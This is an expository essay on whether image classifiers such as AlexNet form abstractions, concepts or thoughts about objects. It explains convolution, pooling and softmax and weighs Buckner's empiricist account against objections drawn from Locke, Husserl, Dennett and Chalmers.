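# Whether image classifiers form abstractions of objects or have thoughts about them

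## How an image classifier works and what is asked about it

An image classifier is a trained neural network that takes an image and gives a score to each label on a fixed list, such as "ostrich", "crane" or "zebra". It computes the scores through layers of simple arithmetic, and some of the numbers in those layers rise whenever there is an ostrich in the picture. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to describe this. The most modest description is that the network has discarded irrelevant detail. Bolder descriptions are that it has a representation of ostriches, the concept of an ostrich, or the thought that an ostrich is present.

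Classifiers make a good test case for the words "abstraction" and "thought" because they are so simple. A plain classifier does arithmetic on an image and produces a list of scores, and anyone with the model file can read every number in it. A toddler who says "ostrich" also has memories, wants and plans, and any of these might be why we say the toddler has thoughts.

### From pixels to a label

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network that made this kind of classifier famous, now usually called AlexNet. When AlexNet classifies a colour photograph of an ostrich standing on dry grass, a program first shrinks and crops the picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network's only input is 150,528 numbers.

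The first layer performs convolution. It slides a kernel, which is a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). Suppose, ignoring colour, that a kernel has three rows of weights, each −1, 0, +1. At the right-hand edge of the ostrich's neck, dark pixels of brightness 50 meet sky of brightness 200. Each row of pixels there is 50, 50, 200 and contributes −50 + 0 + 200 = 150, so the total is 450. Over plain sky the total is 0, and over the left-hand edge of the neck, where the sky is on the left and the dark pixels are on the right, it is −450. The kernel therefore detects one feature, a vertical edge with its dark side on the left, anywhere in the photograph. Its totals form one channel. AlexNet's first layer has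 96 kernels, each 11 pixels square and three colours deep, and training sets all their weights.

The classifier then replaces every negative total with zero, a step called rectification. The 450 stays and the −450 becomes 0. Without this or a similar step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

Pooling then shrinks each channel. In max-pooling, a window slides over a channel and keeps only the largest value inside it. A window two values wide and two high, moving two places at a time, keeps a quarter of the values. If the edge of the neck shifts by one pixel but stays within the window, the output does not change. AlexNet uses slightly larger, overlapping windows. One round of pooling tolerates a shift of only a pixel or two, but this tolerance grows as later layers repeat the cycle on the output of earlier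 ones.

AlexNet has five convolutional layers. From the second layer up, the kernels slide over the previous layer's channels instead of pixels, so they can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in a corner or, in later layers, corners and colours that make up a texture. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced strong activations in a close relative of AlexNet back to the pixels that caused them. The network's second layer responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, the third to textures such as mesh, and the fourth to more specific things such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Some channels in the fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

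After its convolutional layers, AlexNet has two layers of 4,096 units each. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer below and sets negative results to zero. The final linear layer has 4,096 weights for each label. It computes the ostrich score by multiplying each activation by the matching ostrich weight, then adding up the products and a constant. The score is $z_{\text{ostrich}} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{ostrich}} \cdot \mathbf{a} + b_{\text{ostrich}}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of activations.

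A score can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the list has only three labels, with scores of 5 for ostrich, 3 for crane and 1 for zebra, raising e to each score gives 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 171.2, gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounding accounts for the extra hundredth). Scores of 105, 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the list has no entry for "none of these", so even a photograph of a teapot gets probabilities for ostrich, crane and zebra that add up to 1. An output of 87 per cent for ostrich therefore means only that ostrich scored higher than the other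 labels on the list by a certain margin.

### Where the weights come from

The weights start out random. Training runs the network on a labelled photograph and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.14 if the label is "ostrich" and would be 2.14 if it were "crane". An algorithm called backpropagation works out, layer by layer from the top down, how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the probability minus 1 for the correct label and the probability itself for every other label. With "ostrich" as the correct label, the slopes are −0.13 for ostrich, +0.12 for crane and +0.02 for zebra, so the step pushes the ostrich score up, the crane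 score down by nearly as much, and the zebra score down only slightly. Training AlexNet meant repeating such steps over 1.2 million images, 128 at a time, for five to six days. The training also used shifted crops and mirror images of each photograph, so some of the network's tolerance of changes in position comes from its training images and not from pooling.

This procedure contains no description of necks, feathers or birds. Any feature that separates the pictures labelled "ostrich" from those labelled "crane" will lower the loss, whether or not it has much to do with ostriches. The labels also have flaws. AlexNet's images came from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs whose makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) report in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that ImageNet's standard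 list of 1,000 labels has two separate entries called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. The shared name doesn't affect AlexNet, because it uses a label only as a position on a list. The "tiger cat" entry is a worse problem. It should hold striped domestic cats, but Kisel and colleagues estimate that nearly a quarter of its training images show tigers.

Many newer classifiers are built or trained differently, though according to *How many labels do you need?* (2026) convolutional networks trained on ImageNet remain the standard approach in applied marine work. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the picture into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates every patch's list with a weighted blend of the lists from all the others. Convolution builds in the assumption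 that neighbouring pixels belong together, whereas a transformer has to learn most of this from data. Other networks train almost entirely without labels. The training program shows the network differently altered views of one photograph and adjusts the weights until the outputs agree. Labels are used only at the end, to train a linear layer on top. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found in *DINOv3* that a network trained this way matches the ImageNet accuracy at which label-trained networks have levelled off. People still shape what such a network learns. Lao (2026) points out in *Position* that a photographer who centres an animal in the frame has already marked it out as an object.

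### Activation space, vehicles and contents

The activations of AlexNet's last 4,096-unit layer for one photograph are the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called that layer's activation space. Every other layer has its own. In a hypothetical layer with two units, one unit's activation rises with long necks and the other's with dark patches. An ostrich photograph lands at (8, 6), a crane at (7, 1) and a zebra at (1, 5). The neck unit barely separates the ostrich from the crane, and the patch unit barely separates it from the zebra. But 0.8 times the neck activation plus 0.6 times the patch activation is 10 for the ostrich, 6.2 for the crane and 3.8 for the zebra, which separates the ostrich from both. The weights in such a sum define a direction in activation space, which can track a property that no single unit tracks. The ostrich weights in AlexNet's final linear layer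 define one such direction.

Zeiler and Fergus used distances in the space to measure how a network responds to changes in an image. They shifted, resized and rotated five images and measured how far each point moved. Small changes moved the point a long way in the first layer but much less near the top. The network's output changed little when the images were shifted or resized, but it generally changed when they were rotated, except for objects that look the same when turned. Buckner (2019), in *Deep Learning*, describes pooling units that take the strongest response from kernels tuned to different orientations, which would give tolerance of rotation too. AlexNet's pooling, however, combines a single kernel's responses at different positions, not responses from kernels tuned to different angles, so the rotation result is about what one would expect.

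The field's vocabulary makes it harder to say what inside the network might be about ostriches, because researchers use the word "feature" both for a property of the image and for the part of the network that responds to it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (Williams, 2024) collects examples of this double usage. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), for instance, mostly uses the word for properties of the input, but also counts curve detectors, which are parts of the network, as features. The double usage continues, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space.

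Williams recommends an older distinction from the philosophy of mind, between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the part of the system that represents something, such as a unit, a direction or a region of activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as an ostrich, a curve or a texture of loose feathers. "Feature" can then go back to meaning a property of the picture or the world. The distinction matters because someone can find the vehicle and still be wrong about the content. A direction that activates for nearly every ostrich photograph might represent ostriches, long bare necks or shaggy black plumage, and the photographs that activate it most strongly may not settle which.

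### Four claims in order of strength

The weakest claim is that the network abstracts. In Buckner's sense, this means that its later layers put images into a format that tolerates more nuisance variation, his term for differences such as position, size and pose that don't affect the category. The measurements above already support this claim for position and size.

A stronger claim is that the network represents ostriches. Engineers often call any pattern of activation a representation, and in that sense the claim is true but uninformative. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use the word more strictly, for an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A network could abstract very well without representing ostriches in this sense. Zeiler and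 Fergus examined one fifth-layer channel that responded most strongly to image patches that seemed to have little in common. Their method showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. A classifier whose ostrich score depended only on dry grass would tolerate any change in the bird's pose, because it would ignore the bird. It might label most ostrich photographs correctly without having any state that was about ostriches. Zeiler and Fergus's network generally relied on the object itself. When they slid a grey square over test photographs, the probability of the correct label fell sharply once the square hid the object.

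A still stronger claim is that the network has the concept of an ostrich, meaning a representation of the category that it can use in thinking. People who have the concept can wonder whether ostriches swim, picture one with their eyes shut, or conclude that the ostrich behind the fence is a bird. A classifier might have a direction that represents ostriches but only ever raises one score out of a thousand. By any demanding standard, that network would lack the concept. Philosophers disagree about how demanding the standard should be, and much of the dispute over classifiers depends on that.

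The strongest claim is that the network thinks about ostriches. Having the concept of an ostrich is not enough for this, since a zoologist in dreamless sleep has the concept but is thinking about nothing. Williams and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, also distinguish representing an object or a property from representing a proposition. A vehicle that represents an object or a property works roughly like a word, while a proposition, such as that an ostrich is present, is more like a sentence. A system can take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as believing that the house is on fire or intending it to be. A thought needs both some content and an attitude to it. The softmax output of 0.87 could be read as such an attitude, a fairly confident judgement that this is an ostrich. It could also be read as the last step of a long calculation, whose outputs would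 add up to 1 across the list of labels even if the image showed a teapot.

Someone can accept a higher claim in this ranking without accepting every claim below it. For example, someone who requires very little of a thought may accept that classifiers have thoughts while doubting that they have concepts in any rich sense. There are four positions on these claims. Buckner holds that classifiers form real abstractions, of a kind that empiricist philosophers since Locke have tried to explain. On a more lenient view, classifiers have thoughts in a thin sense, which requires only a state that involves a stance on some content. Florian Boge credits them with "functional concept proxies", inner structures that serve some of the functions of a concept but fail in cases where a concept would not. A fourth view, which draws on Ned Block's account of the border between seeing and thinking, treats recognition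 as perception, so a network could become excellent at recognising ostriches without having any thoughts about them.

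## The view that classifiers form real abstractions

In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2018) argues that convolutional networks perform abstraction, which empiricist philosophers described more than three hundred years ago but never explained. Empiricists hold that knowledge comes from the senses. But people perceive only particular things, such as this ostrich or that chair, and they can also think about ostriches and chairs in general. The empiricists used "abstraction" to mean whatever leads from the particular things to the general idea. Buckner claims that trained classifiers show how a physical process can do this, and that the visual cortex of mammals probably does it in broadly the same way.

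### Locke's triangle and Hume's puzzle

In 1690 John Locke pointed out that even the general idea of a triangle is hard to form. It has to cover right-angled, equilateral and lopsided triangles, so it cannot have the angles of any one of them, and Locke concluded that it must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley read this as a description of a mental picture with contradictory properties, and in 1710 he mocked it by asking whether two children must combine countless inconsistencies before they can chat about their "sugar-plums and rattles".

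Berkeley and, later, David Hume thought people could reason without any such idea. On their account, someone who wants to know what is true of all triangles thinks of a particular triangle, lets it stand for the rest, and ignores whatever is peculiar to it. This works only if the example is suitable. A triangle's altitudes, for instance, are the lines from each corner that meet the opposite side, or its extension, at a right angle. Someone who pictures only triangles with angles all less than 90 degrees will think the altitudes always cross inside the triangle, but they cross outside it when one angle is more than 90 degrees. Hume noticed that people often think of the right examples at the right moment, and attributed this to a kind of magical faculty that human understanding cannot explain. Buckner's title refers to this faculty.

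Buckner distinguishes three accounts of abstraction. In Locke's account, abstraction as subtraction, the mind compares triangles and leaves out whatever differs between them. But it is hard to say what to leave out. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) repeats an old objection that someone who compares cherries with raw meat and drops the differences arrives at the useless idea of red, juicy food. Defining a triangle by its three lines and three angles would not help either, because vision starts from light falling on receptors, and lines and angles also look different each time.

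In abstraction as representation, the account Berkeley and Hume preferred, an example stands in for the category. This account does not explain how the example is chosen. Abstraction as invariance, which comes from mathematics and logic, identifies a general property with whatever stays the same under some set of changes. For instance, the number of eggs in a box is the same in whatever order one counts them. This account suits numbers but is too strict for everyday categories, since there may be nothing that a throne, a bar stool and a beanbag all share and that other things lack.

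Buckner keeps the idea of invariance but makes it a matter of degree. One representational format is more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation that interferes with those tasks. The direction a bird faces is a nuisance when the task is to tell ostriches from cranes, but the bird's species is a nuisance when the task is to tell which way it faces. A format that is more abstract for one of these tasks may therefore be less abstract for the other. The format must also leave the tasks possible, which rules out a layer that tolerates all variation by giving the same activations for every picture.

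Even a supermarket scanner meets this definition, since it gives the same number for a barcode at any angle. Buckner can accept that. Classifiers differ from scanners because they overcome much more variation, in categories that nobody knows how to define, and learn to do so from examples.

### Untangling

Buckner uses an analogy from the neuroscientists DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust to explain how a network achieves this tolerance. In the space of raw pixels, where each photograph is one point, photographs of ostriches occupy one region, or "manifold", and photographs of cranes occupy another. The two are like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, because an ostrich seen from the front can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a crane seen from the front than to the same ostrich seen from behind. A classifier has to uncrumple the ball until a flat cut can separate the sheets. AlexNet's final linear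 layer can only make flat cuts, so the earlier layers have to do the uncrumpling.

Two made-up categories show what this involves. One is the disc of points within distance 1 of the origin of a plane, and the other is the surrounding ring of points between distance 2 and distance 3. No straight line can separate them. Each point of the ring has another directly opposite it, with the origin halfway between, so a line with the whole ring on one side would also have the origin, which is in the disc, on that side. Replacing the two coordinates with the single number $x^2 + y^2$ lets a threshold of 2 separate the categories, because this number is at most 1 in the disc and between 4 and 9 in the ring.

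AlexNet has no squaring step, but rectification, which sets negative results to zero, can also separate the disc from the ring. If four rectified units compute $x$, $-x$, $y$ and $-y$, their outputs add up to $|x| + |y|$. This sum is never more than about 1.41 in the disc and never less than 2 in the ring, so a threshold of 1.7 works. Without rectification, the units could only produce another straight-line boundary.

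The ring also illustrates how Buckner reads Locke. Every point in the ring lies at a particular angle from the origin, but the ring as a whole does not, and this is no contradiction. In the same way, the general idea of a triangle could be a region of activation space with a point in it for every kind of triangle. Berkeley's joke does not count against this view, because the region is not a picture of a triangle and nobody has to imagine it. It is doubtful that Locke had anything like this in mind, but Buckner is more interested in explaining why networks succeed than in settling historical questions.

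In Buckner's account, max-pooling discards detail. Suppose a kernel that detects vertical edges gives the outputs 0, 0, 7 and 1 at four neighbouring positions. If the bird in the image moves one place to the left, the outputs become 0, 7, 1 and 0. A pooling unit that covers all four positions passes on 7 both times. The next layer can still respond to a strong vertical edge in that area, but it no longer receives the edge's exact position. Locke never named a mechanism that could subtract details to form an abstraction. Max-pooling does a little of this subtraction without a definition of an edge or an ostrich.

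AlexNet's pooling helps only a little, though, and with changes of position rather than angle. Most of the tolerance of pose must therefore come from the weights of later layers, which can combine the responses to a front view with those to a side view. Buckner allows that max-pooling may be just one of several ways to get the effect, and vision transformers classify images without it. The definition of abstraction still holds, because it concerns the format of a representation rather than how the network produces it.

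A network with a single hidden layer and enough units can in theory approximate any continuous function, so one might object that none of this is new. Buckner answers that nobody could train such a network to do what deep ones do, or run it at a similar speed. Convolution applies the same few weights everywhere in the image, which makes edge detection roughly 60,000 times more efficient in a textbook example that Buckner cites.

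### Chairs, there and back

Buckner chose chairs as the test case because the roboticist Rodney Brooks had used them in 1991 as an example of what AI could not do. Brooks complained that no vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images, and that researchers did all the abstraction themselves before giving a problem to the machine. Chairs were the hardest category in Pascal VOC 2012, a collection with 11,530 training and validation images and 20 categories of object. Buckner wrote in 2018 that convolutional networks still labelled them with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy, across great differences in angle, size and surroundings. This is good evidence that the networks tolerate such variation, but weaker evidence that they had picked out the chairs themselves, since tables and dining rooms tend to appear with them.

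Buckner reports that Hong and colleagues found in 2016 that nuisance properties are easiest to read off from a network's deepest layers, which seems at first to contradict the idea of subtraction. Buckner even suggests that these layers contain more information about such properties than one can recover from the raw input. The network computes every layer from the pixels, so deeper layers can't literally add information about the input, but they can make it easier for a simple read-out to extract. The pixels determine where the ostrich is, but finding it requires being able to tell which pixels belong to it. Once a layer has channels that respond to ostrich heads, the place where they respond most strongly gives the ostrich's position, at least roughly.

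A representation can tolerate nuisance variation without deleting it. For example, one can describe each point of the disc and the ring by its distance from the origin and its angle. The distance determines the category, and the angle preserves the nuisance variation separately. Because the angle is kept, one can also recover the original point. A distance of 2.5 and an angle of 90 degrees give (0, 2.5).

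Buckner hopes to solve Hume's puzzle by suggesting that a system that turns examples into abstractions might run the same transformations in reverse to turn abstractions into examples. The evidence is a network that Dosovitskiy, Springenberg and Brox described in 2015, which generated pictures of chairs from many viewpoints, including new chairs partway between two others. A plain classifier cannot do this, because max-pooling discards some of the detail and naively reversing convolution leaves a checkerboard pattern in the picture. Engineers solve these problems by adding assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar contrast, or by training further layers to generate images. The chairs are therefore evidence more about image generators, which share some of a classifier's machinery, than about classifiers.

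Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, uses image generators as models of the imagination. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary from a 2024 panel discussion of the book, objects that they solve a different problem from the one the philosopher Jerry Fodor posed for Hume. Fodor wanted to know what makes the idea of a bell bring up the idea of food in someone who associates the two. A generator can go from the general category of bells to a picture of an individual bell, which is one thing people do when they imagine. It does not explain how past experience of bells and food affects what someone thinks next.

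Similarly, a generator trained on triangles could produce any number of them, but finding out whether altitudes always cross inside a triangle requires one with an obtuse angle. Choosing that triangle takes some grasp of the question, which reversing the transformations does not provide. Buckner gives a plausible account of how a mind could produce examples, but explains much less about how it selects them.

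### The limits Buckner sets

The claim concerns an individual's own representation of a category, which the 2023 book calls a "conception". Philosophers in the tradition of Gottlob Frege think a concept must be something different people can share, with an objective standard for applying it correctly. If two networks drew the boundary between chairs and stools in different places, then on Buckner's account each would have its own conception of a chair, and neither would be wrong about the concept.

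Buckner also doubts that convolution and pooling alone could produce abstractions such as number or logical validity. To recognise that there are three of something, a system has to ignore what the things are and how they are arranged. Pooling copes with small shifts in position, but it is not clear how it could be extended to every possible rearrangement of a set. Buckner suspects that a network would need extra components, such as a way to formulate hypotheses about which rearrangements to consider. Hampton similarly suggests that many concepts in everyday thought and language seem to rest on similarity, but that others, including logical and mathematical ones, may not. Buckner's account of abstraction also extends beyond vision. The Go program AlphaGo received its board positions in symbolic form, and its convolutional networks recognised patterns of play that stay much the same when one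 rotates or reflects the board.

Buckner argues that brains and networks belong to one broad type of mechanism, which alternates linear steps that detect features with nonlinear steps that add tolerance. This general claim is plausible, but it predicts rather little about any particular photograph. Buckner doesn't think that networks copy the brain in detail. The pairing of convolution with pooling goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 work on the visual cortex of cats, and neuroscientists have since revised their account of how the cells connect. Networks also misclassify adversarial examples that don't fool people. A 2018 study that Buckner cites found that rhesus monkeys were a better guide than networks to how people perform on individual images.

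### Categories that nobody labelled

In *Throwing light on black boxes*, López-Rubio (2020) supports this view by pointing to categories that nobody had labelled. AlexNet learned to recognise ostriches from photographs already labelled "ostrich", so the people who labelled them may have done the abstracting. The main evidence comes from experiments by Bau and colleagues on networks that classify scenes. Each training photograph had a label for the whole scene, such as "kitchen" or "bedroom", but none for the objects in it. Bau and colleagues still found units that responded to beds, cars and trees.

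To find units that detect objects, researchers took test images on which people had outlined the objects by hand, and looked for units whose strong responses fell mostly within the outlines of one kind of object. Other people then looked at the parts of the images that activated each unit most and described in their own words what those parts had in common. In some networks, most of the units passed. The units that emerged also depended on the training scenes. The same network learned units for tables when trained on kitchens and units for beds when trained on bedrooms. In image generators, such units affect which objects appear. Bau and colleagues found about 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, that were responsible for curtains in pictures of conference rooms. As they switched these units off one by one, fewer and fewer curtains appeared, while other objects appeared as often as before.

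López-Rubio, who adopts Buckner's modest notion of a concept, concludes that many visual categories are "universal and not arbitrary" and do not depend on grammar. The networks process no language, so the conclusion about grammar seems right, at least for them, but "universal" is too strong. A bed is most of what makes a room a bedroom, so people who label bedrooms have indirectly marked out the beds. People also drew the outlines used in the test. A unit that responded to a regular pattern with no name would have failed, so the method could only find categories that people already had. This is generally true of such work, since the methods that Räz (2023) reviews in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* match a network's inner structure with concepts that people can understand.

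Networks that learn without labels at least avoid the worry about bedrooms. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) reports a finding by Tetkova and colleagues that this kind of training tends to make the regions for categories convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. In the earlier example, the disc is convex but the ring is not, because a line between opposite points of the ring runs through the disc. Replacing the coordinates with $x^2 + y^2$ turns both categories into intervals, which are convex. Convexity is thus a sign of untangling, and in the networks Tetkova and colleagues studied, it appeared before they were given labels. The more convex the regions were, the better the networks later learned a specialised task from labels.

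Convolution builds into these networks the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued that this amounts to innate knowledge, which an empiricist should not allow. In his 2023 book, Buckner responds by revising Hume's principle that all simple ideas are copies of sense impressions. In Buckner's version, simple concepts come from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions". By this standard, the assumption behind convolution is acceptable because it applies to many kinds of data, including non-spatial ones, and contains nothing about birds or furniture. Locke and Hume themselves assumed that people are born with general abilities such as memory, and denied only that they are born with ideas.

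The book's larger thesis is that several such general-purpose faculties, working together, can account for rational thought. Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, praise the book's use of machine learning to inform philosophy, but complain that Buckner never states this thesis precisely enough to derive predictions from it. They also find little in the book to guide engineers. The definition of abstraction is more precise, since one can measure how far a layer's activations move when the picture changes, but it doesn't settle every comparison. If one layer tolerates more rotation and another tolerates more change of size, neither is more abstract until someone decides how much each kind of tolerance matters for the task.

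### Whether similarity leads in a circle

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's description of what convolutional networks do and concludes from it that they cannot have concepts. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, used the same argument against the empiricists. A red triangle is like a red square in one respect and like a green triangle in another, and something has to determine what these respects are. If the network has only similarities to work with, the respect in which the two red things are alike can only be their similarity to red things in its training images. But those images were also alike in many respects, so the same question arises about them, and again at every further step.

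Lopes also argues, as Fodor did, that explaining identity by similarity is circular. To say that two things are alike, one has to say in what respect, and that respect must be identical in both, so similarity presupposes identity. Lopes thinks Krizhevsky and colleagues made this mistake in the original AlexNet paper when they treated two images as similar for the network if their activations in the last hidden layer were close together.

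Husserl and Lopes are right about distance. If the first coordinate stands for redness and the second for triangularity, the red triangle is at (1, 1), the red square at (1, 0) and the green triangle at (0, 1). The red triangle is exactly 1 away from each of the others, so one can't tell from those two distances that it shares a colour with the square and a shape with the green triangle. Otsuka makes the same point about similarity in general, arguing that one has to choose the relevant dimensions and decide how much each should count before measuring it.

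But a network has weights as well as distances. A unit with weights (1, 0) gives 1 for both red things and 0 for the green one. A unit with weights (0, 1) gives 1 for both triangles and 0 for the square. The weights fix the respect in which things are alike, and they are the same for every image, so they provide the kind of identity that Husserl asked for. Training set them by following the slope of the loss, without relying on an earlier judgement of similarity. A coin-sorting machine similarly groups coins by diameter because they all pass the same row of slots, and it needs no idea of diameter to do so. Clatterbuck and Gentry, who write about how people learn radically new concepts, likewise argue that learning can transform the underlying space of features and so create new similarities. The regress threatens a theorist who tries to define redness using only the word "similar", which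 a network doesn't have to do.

Lopes could reply that such a unit responds to whatever is red-like, which is not the same as representing red. That is a fair objection about content, but it also applies to Lopes's own proposal, in which a network learns what is cat-like and, once it comes close enough, triggers a separate symbol, CAT, in an innate "language of thought". The symbol is supposed to lock on to the property of being a cat, an idea Lopes takes from Fodor, but this too raises the question of why the symbol means "cat" and not "cat-like".

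The part of the objection that concerns objects is harder to answer. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that representing an object, and not just a recurring kind of stuff, requires the means to say "the same one", "another one" and "every one". Without them there are only "half-entities". Lopes notes that children seem to meet this standard before they master a language, and infers that the means must belong to thought. A plain classifier lacks these means. It can give the label "ostrich" to a photograph of one ostrich and to a photograph of six. It also gives the same pair of labels to two pictures of one ostrich as to pictures of two different ostriches, and telling these cases apart would not lower its training loss. Detection systems, which draw a box around each chair in a room, do separate one chair from the next, but they do not link a chair in one photograph to the same chair in another.

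Lopes grants that engineers with modest aims can ignore all this. Buckner can ignore it too, since his claim is about the representation of categories and he never credits classifiers with Fregean concepts. But it limits what a classifier's abstraction amounts to. If the label "ostrich" corresponds to any English sentence, it is closer to "it's raining" than to "there is an ostrich over there".

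## The view that classifiers have thoughts in a thin sense

On the lenient view, a system has a thought if it takes a stance that can be right or wrong. "It's raining" is a thought, for example, even though it picks out no particular object. The system doesn't need consciousness, language or the ability to tell one ostrich from another. Psychologists and philosophers already apply standards nearly this low to animals and simple machines.

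### Pigeons that sort photographs

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, trained eleven hungry pigeons to sort colour slides. Four learned to pick out pictures showing a tree or any part of one, three learned water, and four learned a particular young woman, photographed on and off for about a year. In each daily session, a pigeon saw 80 slides, about half of which showed the target. Pecking a key during those slides sometimes produced food. Pecking during the others never did, and could keep the slide on the screen longer. The trees appeared in all four seasons, near and far, and were often partly hidden. The pictures without trees included a stalk of celery and a vine on a cement wall, and those without the woman included one of her husband wearing her scarf.

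After about 75 sessions with a pool of several hundred pictures, the pigeons had ten sessions with only new pictures. The researchers estimated how often a pigeon pecked faster at a picture with the target than at one without it. They counted only pecks made before any food arrived, so that the pigeons could not use the food to tell whether the target was present. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The averages were 0.85 for trees and 0.79 each for water and the woman, about the same as in training. Engineers often use the same measure, called the area under the ROC curve, to grade classifiers.

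Herrnstein and colleagues also chose new pictures that people would find easy or hard. On the hard ones, nine of the eleven pigeons fell to roughly chance. On the easy ones, four pigeons did better than usual, five did about as well as usual, and two that had just been through the hard set failed. The pigeons were therefore almost certainly responding to something in the pictures, and it at least roughly matched what people look for.

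The researchers called this ability a concept because they could find no simpler explanation. The pigeons did not need a tree to be green, leafy or upright, and they did not mistake celery for one. No list of visual elements seemed to fit all the trees and nothing else, so the best description of the pigeons' behaviour had to mention trees. Herrnstein and colleagues wrote, "The constancy is in the world of distal objects", meaning the things themselves rather than the patterns of light they send to the eye.

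In the same paper they doubted that anyone could yet instruct a machine to identify acorns or cats. Classifiers now do this with photographs they were never trained on, so anyone who concludes from this experiment alone that the pigeons have a concept should conclude the same about a good classifier. Alternatively, if layers of weighted sums can sort photographs, doing so may be weaker evidence of a concept in pigeons than it seemed. Some comparative psychologists explain the pigeons' sorting as generalisation from perceptual similarity, which they distinguish from learning abstract concepts. Herrnstein and colleagues had anticipated this explanation and replied that nobody had a satisfactory theory of generalisation either.

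Having a concept of trees is also not enough for thinking that there is a tree on the screen. It is natural to credit the pigeon with the thought as well, because it wants food and acts to get it.

### Predicting a system from its beliefs

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes this kind of explanation the test of whether something has beliefs. It describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out what the system is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in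 this last way is a believer in the fullest sense. He applies the strategy to chess computers, explaining that they don't take a knight because they know they would lose a rook, and even to clams and thermostats.

Dennett argues that talk of beliefs and desires picks out real patterns, which persist through a great deal of physical variation. This is his answer to the objection that describing something as having beliefs can be useful even if it has none. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage about a Martian who can chart the physical path of everything on Earth but knows nothing of the intentional strategy. An ordinary person's correct prediction about other people would look like a miracle to the Martian.

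One could predict a classifier's output in the same way, by supposing that it believes there is an ostrich in the picture and wants to give the right label. This would usually work, but the predictions would not be voluminous. Anyone who knows that the network was trained to reproduce people's labels can also make the same prediction from the design stance. In chess, by contrast, few people could predict the computer's next move by working through its program, while attributing beliefs and goals to it suggests a new prediction at every turn. A plain classifier is therefore a poor example of a believer by Dennett's definition.

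### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) looks inside an AI system as well as at its behaviour. He distinguishes finding the concepts active in the system from finding its propositional attitudes, such as what it believes or wants. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either could be a goal, a belief or only a supposition.

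Researchers often look for concepts with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. If the probe can distinguish activations caused by cat pictures from those caused by other pictures, the network contains information about cats. But this finds only the concept *cat*, not a proposition such as "the cat sat on the mat". Chalmers contrasts this with work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes could detect whether a particular square held a black tile. When the researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The activations represented something that could be true or false, that the square held a tile of a certain color, and the network used them to choose its moves.

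The ostrich direction in AlexNet is like the cat probe. The final linear layer has the same form as a linear probe, except that it was trained together with the rest of the network. The output of 0.87 is harder to interpret. It could be a credence, or degree of belief, though the network contains no sentence that the credence could be about. Chalmers does not require one. His "generalized propositional attitudes" include a mouse's map-like representation of places, which can be accurate or inaccurate without resembling a sentence. The content of such a state might be a set of possible situations, which for the ostrich score could be those in which an ostrich is in front of the camera.

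Softmax is an obstacle to this reading because it gives even a picture of a teapot some probability of being an ostrich. It makes more sense to read the output as a conditional credence that if the picture shows one of the things on the list, the probability that it shows an ostrich is 0.87. A picture of something not on the list would then not prove the credence wrong. Chalmers distinguishes beliefs, which people keep while they sleep and which a network would store in its weights, from judgements, which happen at a particular time and would show up in its activations. An ostrich score could only be a judgement, and it is gone when the network processes the next picture.

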